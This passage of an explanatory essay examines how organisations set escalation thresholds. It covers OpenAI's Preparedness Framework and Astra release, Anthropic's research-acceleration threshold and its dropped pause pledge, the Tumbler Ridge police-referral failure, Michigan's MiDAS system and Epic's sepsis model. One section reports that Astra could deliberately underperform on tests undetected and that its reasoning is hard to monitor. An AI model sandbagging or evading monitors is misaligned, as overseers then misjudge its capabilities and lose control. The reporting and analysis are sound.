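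Version 2 lists detailed security controls for High models but none for Critical ones. When OpenAI published it in April 2025, it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra was already suspected of reaching that level, OpenAI still described a revision as future work. It was therefore working out what a Critical model needed while preparing to release one. The clinic's managers set their limits before testing to avoid this position. In OpenAI's defence, it is hard to design protections for capabilities that no model has yet shown, and the company delayed the work while it designed them.

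OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the definite rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards had to address two dangers, that a criminal could use the model for an attack and that the model could do something harmful that nobody had asked for. OpenAI addressed the first by training Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further automated checks are meant to stop what the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

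Classifiers address the second danger by checking the model's reasoning and actions, and they can stop a task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task ends.

That review makes the user part of the escalation path for a model with Critical capabilities. These warnings should be rarer than routine prompts, but Anthropic's hired testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so OpenAI would need to test how well users respond to them. As evidence, the framework suggests studies showing that people with the relevant expertise reliably understand a warning and act on it before significant harm occurs.

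OpenAI can release a model at any capability level, even Critical, if it judges the safeguards good enough. The decision therefore depends more on how much protection OpenAI considers enough than on the rating.

### Why the thresholds are hard to apply

OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, calls the High standard vague and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. If the automated checks stopped 99% of the harmful requests that Astra failed to refuse, two readers could both apply the framework correctly and still disagree about whether that was sufficient or reckless.

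Developers have good reason not to rely on a test score alone. OpenAI has retired the tests it used to identify High cyber capability because recent models do too well on them. A framework that defined the threshold as a score on those tests would now be useless. A description of what a model could do to real systems stays useful longer, but somebody has to decide whether the test results fit it.

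The thresholds behind such a decision can also be uncertain. OpenAI says in the system card that it is difficult to set an indicative threshold for three of the four biology tests it now uses to look for Critical capability. It chose the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all of them, in one case 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. A small error in that threshold wouldn't change the result for Astra, but it could for a later model that scored 0.58.

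Tests also show only what the testers managed to get the model to do. OpenAI treats a score of 80% on one of its 60-question biology tests as a sign of High capability. Astra scored 63%, but its safety training had led it to refuse some questions or answer them only in part. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts those responses as correct. This added 16 correct answers and raised Astra's score to 90%, above the threshold.

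OpenAI used the higher figure and treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Under its framework, a single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools or more time may reveal more. One success can prove that a model has a capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The clinic is in the opposite position, because each correct reply adds a little evidence that its assistant is safe.

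A model could also do badly on tests on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on tests without detection when researchers pushed it to, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of low capability than it used to be. The framework's remedy is either to find a test that overcomes deliberate underperformance or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's capabilities.

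The developer makes all these judgements about its own product. Delay is expensive, and OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security measures alone. A company that expects a rival to release a similar model next month has a strong incentive to judge its own safeguards sufficient.

The staff who assess models also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over the team that assessed catastrophic risks at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July, shortly before the Astra decision, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI is right, outsiders cannot easily tell how many people do this work or how much influence they have.

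Outside testing helps, and for Astra it included work by Irregular, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the AI Security Institute. But OpenAI commits to such testing only when it considers it warranted and feasible. The institute had limited time to assess how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, and its assessment didn't include agent tasks. None of these organisations can block a release, and OpenAI could approve the release of a Critical model by itself. In Utah, by contrast, a company that wants to prescribe acne cream by AI needs a state regulator's written approval before it can reduce physicians' checking.

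OpenAI has since proposed a higher standard for its own training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

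### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. If models help build their successors, dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than people can test for them or design safeguards. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects this acceleration.

On 10 November 2026, in an amended securities filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

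Five days earlier METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

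METR found a substantial speed-up already under way, while Anthropic relied on what it expected. The two accounts may be compatible, because models can improve quickly at tasks where success is easy to check, while research as a whole speeds up less because it also depends on choosing good questions and waiting for experiments. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its reason was that the material could help other developers move faster too. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's summary.

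A threshold that covers expected capabilities lets a company start on safeguards before it can measure a dangerous acceleration. If it waited for that measurement, the next model might be finished before the safeguards were. But the company makes the forecast, so it can influence when the threshold is met. Anthropic's statement is also harder to interpret because it appears in a securities filing. Investors can sue over risks that a company fails to disclose, which gives it a reason to declare the threshold met early. In an ordinary safety report, commercial pressure may instead encourage it to wait.

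The August report is the more worrying part of the episode because a company uses its risk report to decide whether to go ahead. If the report understates a risk, the company can go ahead when it should not, even if everyone follows the procedure. The outside review caught the problem, but only after the report was finished. External review would be more useful if the company had to answer the criticism before making its decision.

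The companies' thresholds for this risk are also hard to compare. OpenAI rates a model Critical in self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. METR's estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, on a different measure and from a later starting point. In September OpenAI rated Astra below even its High threshold for self-improvement. Astra had solved 78% of 41 real research bugs that had each taken experienced staff hours or days. So if one company announces that it has met its threshold and another announces that it hasn't, we can't tell which has the more powerful research assistant.

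### The dispute over promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a firmer consequence for crossing a threshold. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The prospect of a pause gives a team a strong reason to finish safeguards on time. The policy had some effect without a pause in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and misuse protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

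In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to TIME, the company kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

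Kaplan's argument is strongest if other developers would carry on while Anthropic paused. The most capable models would then come from companies that may be less careful, and Anthropic would lose much of its influence on regulation and the income that pays for its safety research. A company also might not keep a promise that could put it out of business, in which case other people could be relying on a protection that doesn't exist.

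Critics answered on 18 November 2026, eight days after Anthropic's filing, with a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organised it. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to be the first to build it, and the organisers cite the February decision as part of their case. By 24 November the centre counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The signatories include both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they don't all object to Anthropic for the same reasons.

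The argument against the February change is that a promise to pause is valuable exactly when it is hard to keep. If every developer will stop only when the others do, each can cite the others as a reason to continue, and none will stop. The narrower promise has a similar weakness, because two companies with roughly equal models could both truthfully say they weren't in the lead, and neither would have to delay.

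Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR published an unfavourable finding. A policy built on published reports and outside review is meant to produce that kind of scrutiny, but it lacks a stated consequence. Under the 2023 policy, a company that met its threshold for accelerated research would have had to pause unless it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Under the present policy, meeting the threshold doesn't by itself commit Anthropic to stop, even if the safeguards fall short.

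The disagreement depends largely on how rivals would respond, and there is little evidence about that. OpenAI's decisions in August show that a leading developer can halt some training for two weeks, and hold back its largest run for longer, without losing its position, but they don't show what a six-month pause would do. A promise to pause if the other leading developers did the same would answer much of Kaplan's objection, but someone outside the companies would have to verify that they had all stopped.

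## What happens when the threshold for escalation is too high?

After releasing a model, OpenAI still has to decide which ChatGPT users to report to the police, and it sets the threshold for that itself. If the threshold requires a high level of danger, the police hear about few cases. An organisation can easily keep such a threshold too high for years, because needless escalations waste people's time and bring complaints straight away, while a missed case usually goes unnoticed unless something terrible follows.

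### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these events in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026.

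Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and finally herself. According to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), about two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack (Fortune, 2026). It discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

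OpenAI acknowledges all of that about its own conduct, but much less is known about the conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported that they included references to gun violence. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). In early December a US federal judge declined to keep the conversations fully sealed and allowed only narrow redactions. People outside the case can't judge how alarming the conversations looked in June 2025 until they have read them.

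### Four possible faults

The escalation path could have failed in four places, and each would need a different repair.

| Possible fault | What is known | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The detection threshold was too high | The system flagged the first account eight months before the attack | None needed for that account |
| The referral threshold was too high | OpenAI says it would refer the same account today | Looser criteria for telling the police |
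| The wrong people had the final say | Plaintiffs allege that leaders overruled the safety team; OpenAI disputes their account | A rule on who may overrule a recommendation, and how |
| Nobody noticed the second account | OpenAI found it after the attack | Better detection of banned users who return |

In its letter, OpenAI promises to periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. That is sensible, but it would not have helped with the first account, which had already reached a person. A more sensitive detector would only have sent more cases to the same reviewers, who would have applied the same referral threshold.

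The referral threshold is more likely to have been at fault. In June 2025 OpenAI was looking for evidence of planning, which a reviewer could see only if the user had written it down. Under its current rule, set out in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A reviewer can infer such a risk from a user's state of mind or fascination with past attacks, even without a written plan. The company has also made its criteria more flexible to allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack.

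A rule that expects a user to mention a target, the means and the timing can miss most attackers. Suppose that 60% of users preparing an attack mention each detail, independently of the others. Only 0.6³, or about 22%, would mention all three, while 94% would mention at least one. A rule that required only one detail would catch far more attackers, but it would also flag many more novelists, gun owners and angry teenagers. OpenAI hasn't published its old criteria in full, so they may not have strictly required all three.

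The word "imminent" is harder to explain. OpenAI has kept it in its criteria and says it would now refer the account, yet the attack came eight months after the ban. Perhaps the messages suggested that an attack was closer than it was, or perhaps reviewers now interpret the word loosely. If they do, the company should change the wording, because a new reviewer who took it literally could repeat the June 2025 decision not to make a referral.

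The reviewers' choice of responses may also have mattered. A ban stops someone from using ChatGPT to plan violence, but it does nothing about the danger to other people, and the company can no longer monitor that account. It can also lead reviewers to feel that the case is finished. OpenAI could have banned the user and still scheduled a second review.

### Who had the final say?

According to Claims Journal (2026), the plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that an internal safety team recommended referring the chats to the police and that company leaders vetoed this in June 2025. On 2 September 2026, 30 people who had been present at the shooting filed new complaints alleging that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. They believe that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that the chief executive, Sam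 Altman, ratified it. One complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision. He also denied that public relations or politics played any role, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. He did not say, in the quoted statement, whether the investigators had recommended a referral. According to Futurism, OpenAI's defence is that its leaders, unlike its worried safety staff, did not see an imminent threat in the chats. If that is accurate, two groups at the company read the same evidence and disagreed about whether it met the threshold.

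No court has decided which account is true. But honest people will often disagree about whether a case meets a threshold as loosely worded as "credible and imminent", and the outcome then depends on who makes the final decision. One protection, similar to the vetoes at the hypothetical clinic, would be to let trained investigators refer a case unless a named person overruled them in writing. This would leave a record that would settle most of the facts now in dispute, though the decision itself could still be wrong.

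### The second account

OpenAI told the Canadian government that it already had a system to catch banned users who came back, and that the shooter had used a second account despite it. According to Futurism, the plaintiffs dispute that there was any safeguard to evade, and allege that Van Rootselaar followed OpenAI's own instructions for opening a new account after a ban.

OpenAI gave more detail on 7 December 2026, when it asked the court to dismiss the cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch, the company counted over 1,800 refusals by ChatGPT in the shooter's conversations and over 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. OpenAI also said she had complained about updates made in autumn 2025. She can't have done that on the account OpenAI closed in June, so at least part of this history comes from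 her second account.

OpenAI offers the figures as evidence that ChatGPT behaved well. Refusals could also serve as a simple escalation trigger, because software can count them. If a large share of the 1,800 concerned violence, a rule that sent an account to a reviewer after, say, 50 such refusals would have prompted a review long before the end. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. Either no detector flagged it, which would mean the detection threshold was too high after all, or nobody connected the flag with the earlier ban, and the reviewers lacked information that would probably have changed their decision.

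### The lawsuits so far

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first claim in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March 2026. Seven families sued in the United States in April, and the 30 further complaints followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the September complaints on OpenAI's decision to leave a mediation process, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

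In mid-September OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, as Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported. Its lawyers argued that any legal action belonged in British Columbia, according to Proctor (2026), in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. A few days later, on 21 September, the province itself sued in California. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, quotes its claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". (The RCMP is Canada's national police force.)

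On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the province's case and others, this time arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. If the cases go ahead, the claim about the telephone call will be hard to prove. The plaintiffs would need to show what the police could lawfully have done with the messages in June 2025, and whether it would still have made a difference eight months later.

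### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI's present escalation path has four steps, according to its April 2026 description.

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or ask for a closer examination.
3. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
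4. If the risk to others is imminent and credible, OpenAI notifies the police.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote only that it "may" refer such cases. The new wording is firmer, but the company still decides what counts as imminent and credible.

An organisation that lowers a threshold because it was missing dangerous cases should apply the new one to old cases too, starting with the most serious. O'Leary wrote in February 2026 that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer repeated questions about exactly when. If it revised them in the autumn of 2025, it had months before the attack to apply them to the June case, which was already on file. By OpenAI's own account, the new criteria would have sent that case to the police.

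In March, Solomon asked Altman, on Canada's behalf, to have OpenAI reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should go to the RCMP. Altman told him that the work was already under way, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. An OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this to the Canadian technology site BetaKit.

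Altman also agreed to set up a direct contact with the RCMP. That should save time once OpenAI has decided to refer a case, but in June 2025 the company never made that decision. Solomon asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess OpenAI's new safety protocols. The assessment could be more useful if the institute can see real decisions as well as the written rules.

In its post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, published on 30 October 2026, OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. That is a little over two a day, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell how far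 the threshold has moved. They also can't tell from the total whether OpenAI's reviewers are finding most of the dangerous cases or only a few.

The post also describes responses that fall between doing nothing and calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. These steps let reviewers act on a worrying case that doesn't meet the referral threshold. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI doesn't define the warning signs it will act on. The company has promised its first regular safety report for early 2027.

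### Hindsight, privacy and a duty to warn

OpenAI's reviewers did not know in June 2025 what would happen in February. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who are told how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than people who aren't told do. Messages about guns look like obvious warnings once their writer has killed eight people, but few users who send such messages ever attack anyone.

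Hindsight may also affect OpenAI's own judgement, since everyone involved knew the outcome when the company wrote that it would refer the account today. A fairer test would remove the names from the June 2025 messages, mix them into a batch of other flagged accounts, and give the batch to reviewers who had never seen them. If most of those reviewers referred the account, that would be some evidence that the new criteria work.

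The privacy argument against a lower threshold is that a company might report other users' conversations. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes lower, mandatory standards for reporting chatbot activity to the police. In BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, he argues that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and he sees no significant difference with a chatbot. The media commentator Amber Mac replied that chatbots, unlike email, are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. People with violent thoughts may also stop discussing them with ChatGPT or anyone else if they fear a visit from the police.

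A referral can have serious consequences for the person reported. Rijo describes the case of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to the Brazilian authorities, who accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. OpenAI links to the case as an example of referrals disrupting violent plots, and the referral may have saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A company that reports someone should at least hand over both sides of the conversation.

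We can adapt the cost rule for the clinic's drafts to put rough numbers on this. Let p be the chance that a user will attack, B the expected benefit of reporting someone who would, and C the cost of a referral. Reporting is worthwhile when p × B > C. Suppose a referral has a one in four chance of stopping an attack that would kill eight people, and each life is worth $10 million, so B is $20 million. The threshold is then a 1 in 2,000 chance of an attack if C is $10,000, mostly for police time and a frightening visit, but 1 in 20 if C is $1 million because the person may spend weeks in custody.

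Much of the disagreement about the right threshold therefore comes from different expectations of what the police will do with a referral. Companies can justify reporting many people who turn out to be harmless if officers usually respond with a careful conversation and a check for weapons, but they should report far fewer if officers usually make an arrest. The formula also requires more precision than anyone has, since no reviewer can reliably distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance from a 1 in 20,000 chance by reading a transcript.

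Supporters of a legal duty to warn don't want OpenAI to do this weighing alone. Eby called for a national reporting threshold because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own", particularly when they face no consequences for failing to meet it. Canada's privacy law doesn't require a private company to report threatening behaviour to the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people examining these safety systems are the ones who make money from them.

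The best-known model for such a duty comes from psychotherapy. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Under current state law, the duty applies when there is a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty. A therapist does know the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer usually has only a transcript. But under its own criteria, OpenAI no longer expects the user to name a target, so in that respect its voluntary threshold is already lower than California's threshold for therapists.

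A broad duty could easily make companies report too much. If a company faces a lawsuit for each attack it misses and no penalty for reporting harmless people, its safest course is to send the police everything. Geist's comparison with email is more persuasive against a law that would require companies to monitor more conversations than in a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the company had already found the messages and a person had already read them. A narrow duty could apply only when a company's trained reviewers conclude that someone poses a credible threat of serious violence. It would require no new monitoring and would make it much harder for executives to overrule those reviewers quietly.

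### When no person decides at all

People at OpenAI examined the case before deciding not to act, but a Michigan state computer system called MiDAS acted against tens of thousands of people without anyone examining their cases. MiDAS handled unemployment benefits, and from October 2013 to August 2015 it could accuse a claimant of fraud and impose the penalty with no human decision. In effect, the threshold for sending an accusation to a human reviewer was so high that no case could reach it.

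A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' reports and employers' records. One method spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter. A person might earn $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lose the job and claim benefits. Averaging would show earnings of about $460 in every week, including the seven weeks without work, so an honest claim could look as if it hid seven weeks of income.

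The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefits ended. If no answer arrived within ten days, MiDAS made a finding of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could collect it from wages and tax refunds. The system therefore responded to silence with the most harmful outcome available. Fraud also requires intent, which a discrepancy in the records can't establish, however large it is.

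Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the accusations itself. In a first batch of 22,427 fully automated findings, it concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 fully automated findings and found that about 34,000, or 85%, were wrong. A simple audit would have detected this, because at that error rate a random sample of 20 accusations would have contained about 17 wrong ones.

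The agency also reviewed 22,589 findings in which a person had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. Even so, a 44% error rate is indefensible for accusations, and the staff were starting from cases the computer had already labelled as suspicious. Adding a person would not have been enough unless that person had the time, evidence and authority to reject the computer's conclusion.

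The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their due process rights under the Michigan constitution. Later that year the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

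## What goes wrong when a threshold is too low or measures the wrong thing?

Lowering a threshold sends more cases to a person, but when the danger is rare, nearly all of the extra cases are harmless. People often call for a lower threshold after a missed case as terrible as Tumbler Ridge.

Suppose 5 of the hypothetical clinic's 10,000 daily messages, or 1 in 2,000, come from patients who need an ambulance. A detector gives each message a danger score. At the clinic's threshold, it catches 95% of the emergencies and wrongly flags 3% of the other messages. On an average day it flags 4.75 emergencies and about 300 other messages, so only about 1 flag in 64 is for an emergency.

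Let b be the share of messages that are emergencies, s the share of emergencies that the detector catches, and f the share of other messages that it wrongly flags. Then

share of flags that are real = sb/(sb + f(1 − b))

For half the flags to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one false alarm in every 2,100 harmless messages.

Because this score measures danger and not confidence, raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed emergencies. The figures below are invented.

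| Threshold | Emergencies caught | Harmless messages flagged | False alarms a day | Flags per real emergency | Emergencies missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 10% | 1,000 | 203 | 18 |
| Low | 95% | 3% | 300 | 64 | 91 |
| High | 80% | 0.5% | 50 | 13 | 365 |
| Very high | 50% | 0.05% | 5 | 3 | 913 |

At three minutes a message, moving from the low threshold to the high one would save 12.5 hours of reading a day, but the clinic would miss 274 more emergencies a year.

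A very low threshold can even reduce the number of emergencies that nurses act on. Suppose they recognise 98% of the real emergencies when a low threshold produces 300 false alarms a day, but only 90% when a very low one produces 1,000 and approval fatigue sets in. They would then act on about 4.7 emergencies a day at the low threshold and 4.5 at the very low one.

### A sepsis model that alerted often and missed most cases

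A system can also raise too many alarms while missing most of the real cases. The best-known example is a model that Epic, a medical records company, supplied to hundreds of US hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a check of the model's scores for 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 (7%) of which involved sepsis.

At Michigan Medicine's alert threshold, a score of 6, Epic's sepsis prediction model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documents.

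Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, did better than chance. But doctors had already treated many of the patients it caught. Only 183 of the 6,971 flags, about 1 in 38, were for patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time.

Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. It also called the threshold relatively low, suitable for a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net", and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. But Michigan's threshold was within Epic's suggested range, and raising it could only have increased the share of sepsis cases missed, which was already 67%. Lowering it would have flagged more than 18% of patients. No threshold could have fixed both problems, because the score didn't separate patients with sepsis from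 those without it well enough.

### The second version

Epic has since produced a better model. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the company said in June 2022 that hospitals using an update had seen fewer false positives. Hospitals can train version 2, the current version, on their own patient data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, and version 1 between 0.65 and 0.84. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of version 2's flags were correct, about twice the share for version 1.

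TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic cited this study in April 2026 in response to a critical review of its tools. The review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, combined studies of the original sepsis model and found an AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the evidence concerned older models, which is a fair point for hospitals that have switched. But in August 2025, more than 100 health organisations still used version 1, compared with 95 on version 2.

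Even with a much better score, the hospital faces a hard choice of threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases, but it flagged 21% of all visits, and only 11% of those flags were correct. A higher threshold caught 60% of cases, and 20% of its flags were correct. By these figures, raising the threshold would have avoided roughly 23,000 false alarms but missed another 1,300 sepsis cases, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided. At no threshold were more than half the flags correct.

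Hospitals can't simply copy each other's thresholds. In Wong and colleagues' study, catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

The number of false alarms also depends on how researchers count them. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can have hundreds. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, used a threshold of 25 on nearly 32,000 hospital stays, without training the model on local patients. When they used each patient's highest score, there were 6 false alarms for every true one and the AUROC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, there were 24 false alarms for every true one and the AUROC was 0.62. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably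 because an early false alarm could mute a later true one. A hospital that approved the model on the per-patient figures could badly underestimate the workload.

### Scores that work best on easy cases

An escalation trigger should flag the cases where a person's attention would prevent the most harm, but a score may be best at flagging the cases that are easiest to predict. Sepsis, for instance, is much easier to predict after a doctor has ordered tests for it.

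University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test of Epic's original model on 77,000 patients. With scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. That fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors were already worried.

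The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the fault in Epic's sepsis model to how the company defined the start of sepsis during development. Epic used the moment when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict what doctors would notice and when. That makes it least useful for the patients whom doctors overlook. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, found a median warning time of zero minutes.

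Version 2 has largely corrected this. In Wong and colleagues' study, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they used only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, another early sign of suspicion.

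Version 2 still does worst on the sickest patients. In the same study, its AUROC was 0.74 for emergency patients who needed immediate care, 18% of whom had sepsis, and 0.95 for those whom nurses had classed as less urgent, 0.1% of whom had sepsis. Very sick patients tend to have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder for the model to distinguish those who do. The overall AUROC was 0.89, raised considerably by easier comparisons, since about two-thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

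The clinic's detector could look better than it is for the same reason. The clinic needs it to tell a heart attack from heartburn, which is harder than telling chest pain from a question about parking. The clinic should therefore test it separately on messages that describe symptoms.

### One threshold, unequal errors

A single threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined models that answer only when their confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, but it tended to help most for groups on which the model was already accurate.

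One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. The gap between them therefore grew from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair colour in photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

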